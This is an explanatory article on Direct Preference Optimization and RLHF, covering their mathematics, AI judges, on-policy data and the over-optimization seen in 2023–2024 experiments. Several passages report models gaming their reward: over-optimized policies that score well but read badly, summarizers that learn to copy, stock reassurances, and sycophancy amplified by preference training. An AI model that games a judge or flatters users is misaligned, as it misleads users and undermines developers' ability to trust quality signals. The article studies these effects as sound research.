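# Direct Preference Optimization and how repeated rounds of it change a model's writing

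## Training language models on preferences before DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers in which a judge has preferred one to the other. It appeared in 2023, and developers use it to make chat models more helpful and to set the length, formatting and tone of their answers. The judge may be a person, a network trained to score answers, another language model, or the model being trained. Developers often repeat the method in rounds. In each round, the latest model writes new answers, the judge chooses between them, and the model trains on the new pairs. Over several rounds, the text can move steadily toward whatever the judge favours. Drift is a sustained change of this kind in a model's text, whether or not anyone intended it.

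DPO simplifies an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It keeps RLHF's assumptions about what a preference is and its limit on how far training may change a model.

### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on this kind of training, sets out this calculation.

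Such products shrink fast. An answer of 300 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. Logarithms turn the product into a sum of manageable numbers:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, y with the subscript t is its t-th token, and π is the policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. For the three-token answer, the sum is about −4.6. Every token adds a term, so small changes accumulate over a long text. For example, raising the probability of each of 300 tokens by one percent makes the whole answer about twenty times as likely.

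Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to shift these probabilities on purpose. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the log-probability the model assigns to those answers. This is enough to turn a model that continues web pages into one that responds to requests, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes several weaknesses. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a slightly different synonym. It also rewards the model for imitating poor demonstrations. When the model generates text by itself, it can drift into passages unlike anything in the demonstrations.

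Comparisons can avoid this problem. As Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### The InstructGPT recipe

OpenAI first tried training models on comparisons for narrow tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful style and summarizing Reddit posts. In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al.) extended the method to a wide range of requests. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT, and its three training stages became standard. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) still describes the same three stages as the usual pipeline.

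In the first stage, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. In the third stage, the fine-tuned model, called the policy, answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning raised the policy's average score. This combination of a trained reward model and reinforcement learning is called reward-model RLHF.

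Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The labels were noisy, with two contractors agreeing on the same pair of answers only about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted contractors' choices at about the same rate, 72% for contractors whose labels they had trained on and 70% for others.

### From comparisons to scores

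Labelers supply choices, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number to raise. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every answer has some underlying reward r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 0.1 gives the higher-reward answer a win rate of 52.5%, and a gap of 1 gives it 73%. The reward gap equals the log-odds of winning, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the win probability to the loss probability.

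To train the reward model, developers minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point below, so training raises the rewards of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

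Bradley–Terry assigns the same small gap to a 52.5% win rate whether everyone is close to indifferent or two camps of nearly equal size disagree strongly. It also puts accuracy, length, layout and warmth on one scale. If labelers slightly prefer answers with bullet points, then bullet points add a fraction of a point of reward, and nothing in the score separates that fraction from the reward for a correct answer.

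### Reward minus a penalty for moving

A policy trained on the reward alone will find text that scores well and reads badly. Ziegler and colleagues noted that an unconstrained policy would produce incoherent continuations. The standard objective therefore has a second term:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In words, this is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy is a frozen copy of a model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's probability for each answer. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two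 distributions are identical. β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence.

The reward term pushes the policy toward text that the reward model scores more highly. Stiennon and colleagues included the KL term for two reasons: to keep the policy from collapsing to a single kind of answer, and to keep its text similar to the reward model's training data, where the scores are more reliable. If the policy moves too far from that data, its score can keep rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimization. In the story-continuation task of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged only style, so the KL term was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

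A worked example shows how cheap a change of style can be. Suppose that 10% of the reference policy's answers contain a bulleted list, that training raises the share to 50%, and that nothing else changes. The KL divergence is then

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.80 - 0.29 = 0.51 \text{ nats.}$$

Readers would notice if a model began using lists in half of its answers instead of a tenth, but at β = 0.1 the KL penalty for that change is only 0.05 points of reward. This corresponds to a divergence of about 0.5 nats from the original model. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues allowed their policies to diverge by 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerfulness, in continuations of 24 tokens.

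A slight preference for lists can make them much more common, despite the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The objective has an exact solution, given in the same paper: the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a tenth of the reference policy's answers are lists, a list adds 0.22 to the reward, and β is 0.1. The odds of a list then rise by a factor of e^2.2, or about nine, so lists make up half of all answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.22 means that the judge picks the list in only about 55 of 100 otherwise equal pairs. Real training may not get that far. In a test with a known reward, the policies of Ziegler and colleagues still fell well short of the optimum after two million samples.

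The usual algorithm for approaching that optimum was proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the reference policy provides the probabilities for the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. The update then makes tokens more likely if their answer scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. PPO also clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities, which removes the incentive to change any of them much in one update, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy over the whole of training.

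Lambert counts four models that PPO needs at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference policy and the value function. Later algorithms such as GRPO drop the value function but still generate and score new answers throughout training.

### Language models as judges

Collecting human preference data well also costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to Lambert, and deliveries are spread over weeks. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model for part of the labelling in *Constitutional AI*, a December 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic. They gave the model a conversation, two possible answers and a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful answer, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They gathered 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.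 The steps after labelling stayed the same. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, but with too much training the models began adding stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers to hostile prompts.

Several studies in 2023 tested whether a model's labels could replace a person's more generally. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 66% of the time. Their simulated annotators cost $6 per thousand labels, a fiftieth of the human price. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found agreement above 80% on their own questions, again about the same as between people, but noted that model judges have biases, including a preference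 for longer answers.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether AI labels produce policies as good as those trained on human labels. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to those of the supervised model 71% of the time. With human labels the figure was 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The judge did not have to be a stronger model than the policy. For helpful dialogue, the policy's own starting checkpoint scored its answers, and people still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time.

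Human and machine judges can differ in consistency even when their average agreement is equal. People contradict each other and themselves, while labels from a single GPT-4 prompt varied much less. Dubois and colleagues could reproduce the over-optimization seen with human data only after they mixed 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A machine judge with a slight preference for some feature may apply it more consistently than any group of contractors would.

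By 2026 AI feedback was routine. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers build preference pairs with language-model judges, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that uses a publicly available reward model and no new human labels. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without a judge, using only prompts whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. Such programs can't assess tone or readability, so training for style still depends on preferences. According to Lambert, the largest laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the mix of human and AI labels behind their latest models is unknown.

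### Offline and on-policy data

Preference pairs also differ in who wrote the answers. Offline pairs are fixed before training starts, and any model or person may have written the answers. On-policy pairs contain answers written by the model being trained. Lambert notes that practitioners use "on-policy" loosely, often applying it to answers from a recent checkpoint or a closely related model.

The distinction matters because a judgement is most useful on the kind of text the policy currently writes. As the policy changes, its answers look less like the ones the reward model was trained on, and the reward model becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale". Ziegler and colleagues tested collecting fresh human labels throughout training. For summaries, labelers preferred the resulting model to one trained with offline collection about two times in three. For the style tasks, fresh labels made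 no difference, and 5,000 comparisons were enough. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) later held the loss function fixed and varied only the source of the answers. On four datasets, on-policy training generally gave better results for the same KL divergence.

Collecting new labels during training also teaches the model the labelers' shortcuts. In the 2019 experiments, the summarization models learned to copy, and 98% of the sentences they produced for news articles came straight from the source. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, and labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 84% of the time. The researchers partly blamed the continuous flow of labels, which made quality hard to control.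 They recommended collecting a batch of comparisons, training the reward model, freezing it while the policy trains, and then collecting new comparisons from the new policy. Ouyang and colleagues likewise described their second and third stages as repeatable, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised models. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems now rarely stop at a single pass, and their developers update the preference data and the reward models along the way.

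## The DPO objective of 2023 and what a training step does

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced reward modelling and reinforcement learning, the last two stages of reward-model RLHF, with a single supervised training run. They kept the KL-penalized objective and the Bradley–Terry model, and added a change of variables that expresses the reward in terms of the policy.

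### From the best policy to a loss

For a single prompt x, the objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), everything then fits under one logarithm:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

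This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values do not sum to one over all possible answers. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence of π from π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on π, so changing π changes only the divergence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

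For example, a prompt might have only three possible answers, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing these by their sum, Z, which is 2.79, gives new probabilities of 18%, 29% and 53%, so the answer that was least likely is now the most likely.

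Up to this point the result was old, and Ziegler and colleagues had already given the same formula in 2019. It is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^1410 answers of 300 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

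Z(x) is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both. It cancels. Writing y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the probability of the judge's choice becomes

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

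The right-hand side contains nothing but probabilities that language models assign to two known pieces of text. The last step puts the model in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π*, and adjusts its parameters θ to make the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

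The DPO loss is an ordinary classification loss for predicting which of two answers the judge chose. It has the same form as the loss for training a reward model, except that the implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), replaces the reward model's score. The implicit reward is positive for answers that training has made more likely than they were under the reference policy, and negative for answers it has made less likely.

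For each pair, the computation needs the log-probability of each answer under both the policy and the reference policy, four numbers in all. The model generates no new text during training. Lambert points out that, because the reference policy never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities once, before training, and then keep only one model in memory. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, classify DPO as offline reinforcement learning, in which the data are fixed and the model does not explore.

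*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several other methods from the same period that attempted this simplification. SLiC-HF compares the log-probabilities of the two answers and penalizes the model unless the chosen answer leads by a fixed margin. RRHF ranks several answers at once but still needs a reward model to supply the ranking. Neither loss contains a ratio to a reference policy. SLiC-HF came out before DPO but didn't catch on, which Lambert attributes to a mixture of luck and effectiveness.

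### Whether the change of variables loses anything

Rafailov and colleagues proved that an implicit reward is no more restricted than a reward model, which can output any number for any answer. This holds even though the implicit reward has to come from a policy whose probabilities sum to one.

In the DPO paper, two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. For example, adding five points to the reward of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the judge's predicted choices or the best policy, because both depend only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The theorem is that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class gives this reward, which is β log(π*/π_ref) by the formula for r above.

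In the three-answer example, β log Z is 0.103. Subtracting it from the rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 gives implicit rewards of −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097, which are still 0.1 apart. Each class has only one such reward because adding a nonzero constant to it would multiply all of the policy's probabilities by the same factor, and they would no longer sum to one.

The proof requires the reference policy to give every answer a probability above zero. It also assumes that π can be any distribution, but no real network can represent every distribution.

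### The gradient and the weight on each pair

Training lowers the loss by small steps against its gradient, which is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma(\hat r^- - \hat r^+)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

where r̂⁺ and r̂⁻ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The bracket on the right gives the direction of the step: toward parameters that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The factor in front of it, σ(r̂⁻ − r̂⁺), is a weight between 0 and 1. (An appendix to the paper prints this weight with the two answers swapped, but the version in the main text is correct.)

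The weight equals the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer wins. At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are the same model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the rejected answer's implicit reward exceeds the chosen answer's by 2, the weight rises to 0.88. If the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, the weight falls to 0.12 and the pair has little further influence.

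For comparison, Rafailov and colleagues tested unlikelihood training, which has no such weight. It raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Because a log-probability has no lower limit, training can keep lowering it for rejected answers indefinitely. When asked to summarize a Reddit post, the resulting model wrote a word or two and then repeated "when" dozens of times.

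For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training changes the log-probabilities of the two answers in a single pair as follows.

| Answer | Log-probability under the reference policy | Log-probability after training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50 | −51 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Rejected | −48 | −55 | −7 | −0.7 |

Before training, both implicit rewards are zero, so the margin between them is zero and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. After training, the margin is −0.1 − (−0.7) = 0.6. The loss falls to 0.437, and the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.354.

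The chosen answer's log-probability also fell by 1, which left it with 37% of its former probability. The loss still fell because the rejected answer's probability dropped much further, to less than a thousandth of its former value. If the chosen answer's log-probability had instead risen from −50 to −47 and the rejected one's had fallen from −48 to −51, the margin would again be 0.6 and the loss would be the same. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a 2026 course, shows the chosen answer's probability falling in a real training run of a small open model, and later research examined where the lost probability goes.

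The starting log-probabilities of −50 and −48 did not affect the initial loss either. It was 0.693, as it is for every pair, even though the reference policy was about seven times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one. DPO measures how far each answer's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference policy. A policy that moved the chosen answer to −49.5 and the rejected one to −48.5 would therefore rank the pair correctly by implicit reward and still write the rejected answer more often.

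### What β does

In reward-model RLHF, β sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence. DPO has no explicit penalty. Instead, β in its loss determines how much the policy must change to fit a given preference.

Suppose a judge picks one answer over another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. To match this, the policy must shift the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by 1/β. At β = 0.5 the shift is 2 nats, and the ratio changes by a factor of about 7. At β = 0.1 the shift is 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000. Spread evenly over 300 tokens, the larger shift changes each token's probability by only about 3%.

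β also determines how far the model must shift before a pair's weight falls. The weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2, which takes a shift of 4 nats at β = 0.5 and 20 nats at β = 0.1. Each pair therefore keeps moving the model for longer when β is small. As in RLHF, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO does not measure the KL divergence as training proceeds. Lambert describes DPO's final KL divergence as static, in that the dataset and the chosen β determine the result that training moves toward. Reinforcement learning applies a KL penalty to each newly sampled answer, and some systems adjust the strength of that penalty during the run.

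Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, with a learning rate of one millionth. According to Lambert, other developers needed several months to find suitable data and settings, and their main discovery was the importance of surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, the first widely noticed model trained with DPO, appeared in October 2023, followed by Tülu 2 and Llama 3 Instruct.

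### How a small preference changes a style feature

The earlier example, in which lists spread from a tenth of a model's answers to half, is one case of a general rule for features of style. For any two answers a and b to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels once more:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}$$

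*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws two consequences from this ratio. Answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. A fixed difference in reward multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by a fixed factor, so modest differences in reward can become very large differences in frequency.

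Now let the reward depend only on whether the feature is present. An answer with the feature earns b, and an answer without it earns nothing. If a share p of the reference policy's answers have the feature, their combined probability under the best policy is p·e^(b/β)/Z, and that of all other answers is (1 − p)/Z. Dividing the first by the second gives the new odds of the feature:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{b/\beta}$$

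Optimization multiplies the odds by e^(b/β). On the log-odds scale, it adds b/β.

With b = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the factor is e, about 2.72. If a feature appears in 10% of answers, its odds rise from 0.11 (1 to 9) to 0.30, which puts it in 23% of answers, even though the judge picks it in only 52.5% of otherwise equal pairs. The result depends heavily on β. With the same preference, the share rises from 10% to only 12% at β = 0.5 and to 45% at β = 0.05.

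The change also depends on the feature's starting share, p. At b/β = 1, a feature in 1% of answers rises to only 2.7%, and one in 90% of answers rises to 96%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the change in share is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when half of the reference policy's answers have the feature. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but their result holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks.

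When the reward also depends on things other than the feature, the odds of the feature change by a factor equal to the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's answers with the feature, divided by the same average over its answers without it. A feature can therefore spread even if it doesn't affect the judge's preferences, because it tends to occur in answers that are better for other reasons.

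When optimization is weak, the feature spreads if answers with it score higher on average. When optimization is strong, a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can outweigh all the others. Suppose that answers without the feature always get a reward of 0, while 95% of those with it get −0.1 and the other 5% get 0.5. The average reward with the feature is then −0.07. At β = 1, the feature's odds fall by about 6%. At β = 0.1, they rise almost eightfold, the opposite of what a developer would predict from mean scores, because the rare high-scoring answers are weighted by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148.

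### Where the ideal case fails

These formulas describe the exact optimum, which real training does not reach exactly. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealized problem in which the optimizer can set the probability of each answer separately. But in a network, all answers depend on the same parameters, so raising the probability of one changes the probabilities of others.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make a model worse as well as slow its progress. In the paper's example there are three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, and any change that makes A more likely makes B less likely. If almost all the preference pairs compare A with C, A usually wins, so DPO makes A more likely and B, the best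 answer, less likely. If all the pairs compare A with C and β is 10, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. This happens even with unlimited preference data that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The cause is the combination of a limited policy and an uneven choice of pairs, so which answers developers give the judge to compare can matter as much as the judge's opinions. Real networks have billions of parameters, and the example does not establish how often this happens to them.

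DPO also assumes adequate coverage by both the reference policy and the dataset. The formula multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing a feature, so it cannot introduce one whose odds are zero. The dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the implicit reward for the rest depends on how the network generalizes from the pairs it was trained on.

The odds rule also assumes that b is the judge's true average preference. Datasets usually record only one choice per pair, and the loss on a single choice keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. A preference of 52.5% is visible only across many pairs, where the 47.5% of choices that go the other way limit the margin. If the network can memorize individual pairs instead of averaging over them, those opposing choices limit the margin less, and the policy may overshoot. The rule is therefore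 more reliable for predicting the direction and rough size of a change than its exact size.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, small even by the standards of the time.

In the first task, the model received the first two to eight tokens of a film review and had to continue it positively. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and formed all six pairs from each set of four. A sentiment classifier determined which continuation in each pair was preferred. Because the classifier's score was by definition the true reward, they could measure exactly how much reward each method obtained for a given KL divergence. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of divergence. It did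 better than PPO even when PPO used the classifier's own scores instead of those of a learned reward model. This is good evidence that DPO optimizes its objective efficiently, at least for a small model and a simple reward. It doesn't show that the reward is worth optimizing, since a sentiment classifier would score gushing as highly as good criticism.

For summarization, the researchers used Reddit posts and the human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, which were offline pairs because a different model had written the summaries. They trained the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, separately with DPO and PPO. GPT-4 then compared each method's summaries with ones written by people and chose the better one. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the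 generated text is. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate fell sharply and DPO's fell much less. The researchers had hardly tuned β.

They then tested both models on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and PPO won 26%.

People also compared the two models' summaries and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The study was small, with 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, giving 272 judgements on about 150 pairs. GPT-4's preference depended on the prompt. When asked only which summary better covered the important points, it preferred DPO's 47% of the time, which would have made PPO the winner. When the prompt also asked for concision, the figure was 54%. The researchers had noticed that GPT-4 liked longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and they used the second prompt for their main results.

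The usual check on a judge is how often it agrees with people. That would have missed this, because an agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements all lean the same way. GPT-4 agreed with people on 70% of the pairs with the simple prompt and 67% with the other, while people agreed with each other on 65%. The simple prompt therefore scored slightly better, even though it produced the stronger preference for length.

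The third task was dialogue, with pairs from Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. No fine-tuned model was available to use as the reference policy, so the researchers made one by training Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on only the chosen answers. They recommend this step whenever the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, because it brings the reference policy closer to the text in the dataset. After DPO, GPT-4 picked the model's answers over the dataset's chosen answers more than half the time. The only other method that came close was to generate 128 answers to each prompt and keep the one a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for ordinary use.

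This task provides little evidence about how DPO compares with PPO. The only PPO model the researchers could find did no better than the base Pythia model under any prompt or temperature they tried, so they used the best of 128 answers as a rough stand-in for PPO. The published samples also show the limits of a model this size. Asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model correctly answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's preferred answer was 11, which GPT-4 judged better, calling it direct and accurate.

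During the dialogue training, DPO's win rate rose quickly to its peak and later slipped a little. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was over-optimization but left the question open. DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, but its implicit reward comes from the same limited set of human choices that a reward model would learn from, and it can be just as wrong about answers unlike those in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues also asked whether a model trained with DPO could label its own answers to new prompts and keep learning from them.

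## Side effects found within a single round of DPO

In the 2023 dialogue experiment, DPO's win rate peaked early and then slipped, and the original DPO paper left open whether this was over-optimization. Studies in 2024 found the same decline in many more training runs. They also found that models wrote answers much longer than those in the data, and that the chosen answers often became less likely. All of this happened within a single round of DPO, during one or two passes over a fixed set of preference pairs.

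### Win rates that rise and then fall

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with two close relatives, IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. For each preference pair, all three losses depend only on x, the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards. DPO's loss is −log σ(x), IPO's is (x − 1)², and SLiC's is max(0, 1 − x). Unlike the original SLiC, this version includes the reference policy.

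| Margin x | DPO loss | IPO loss | SLiC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is always some push to widen it. With SLiC, that push stops once the margin reaches 1. IPO's loss rises beyond 1, so training reduces any margin above that.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization pairs, using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, win rates rose, levelled off and fell. Runs with small β, which constrains the model only loosely, typically peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Their win rates then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. These models had not yet seen any pair twice,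 so repeated data can't explain the decline.

The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy, won least often and began to decline almost at once. DPO and SLiC gave similar results. IPO kept models closer to the reference policy, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. Smaller experiments with the Gemma 2 model and Anthropic's dialogue data gave similar curves.

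Among models of the same size, the win rate had no clear relation to the usual training statistics, either the loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. A developer therefore has to generate answers and have them judged to find the peak. The judge here was GPT-4, which tends to favour longer text, so the true peak may lie somewhere else.

### A formula for the peak

To describe these curves, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from a 2023 study of reward models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. In that study a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and policies trained against an imperfect copy of it. The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, following

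$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the β in DPO. The gain R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With α = 3 and β = 1, for example, the gain is 5.8 at a divergence of 10 nats, peaks at 7.4 at 55 nats, and falls to 5.0 at 200 nats.

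The DPO experiments used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a parabola in the KL divergence, but a parabola in d, the square root of that divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as d grows than that it follows this exact formula.

Gao and colleagues had also varied the amount of preference data, without finding a clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

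$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The derivation treats optimization as picking the best item from a random sample. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of N answers scores about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. With a budget of K nats, a policy can concentrate on roughly the best of e^K answers, for a gain of √(2K) standard deviations. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so once K passes roughly log M, a larger budget brings no further gain and increases the risk of over-optimization.

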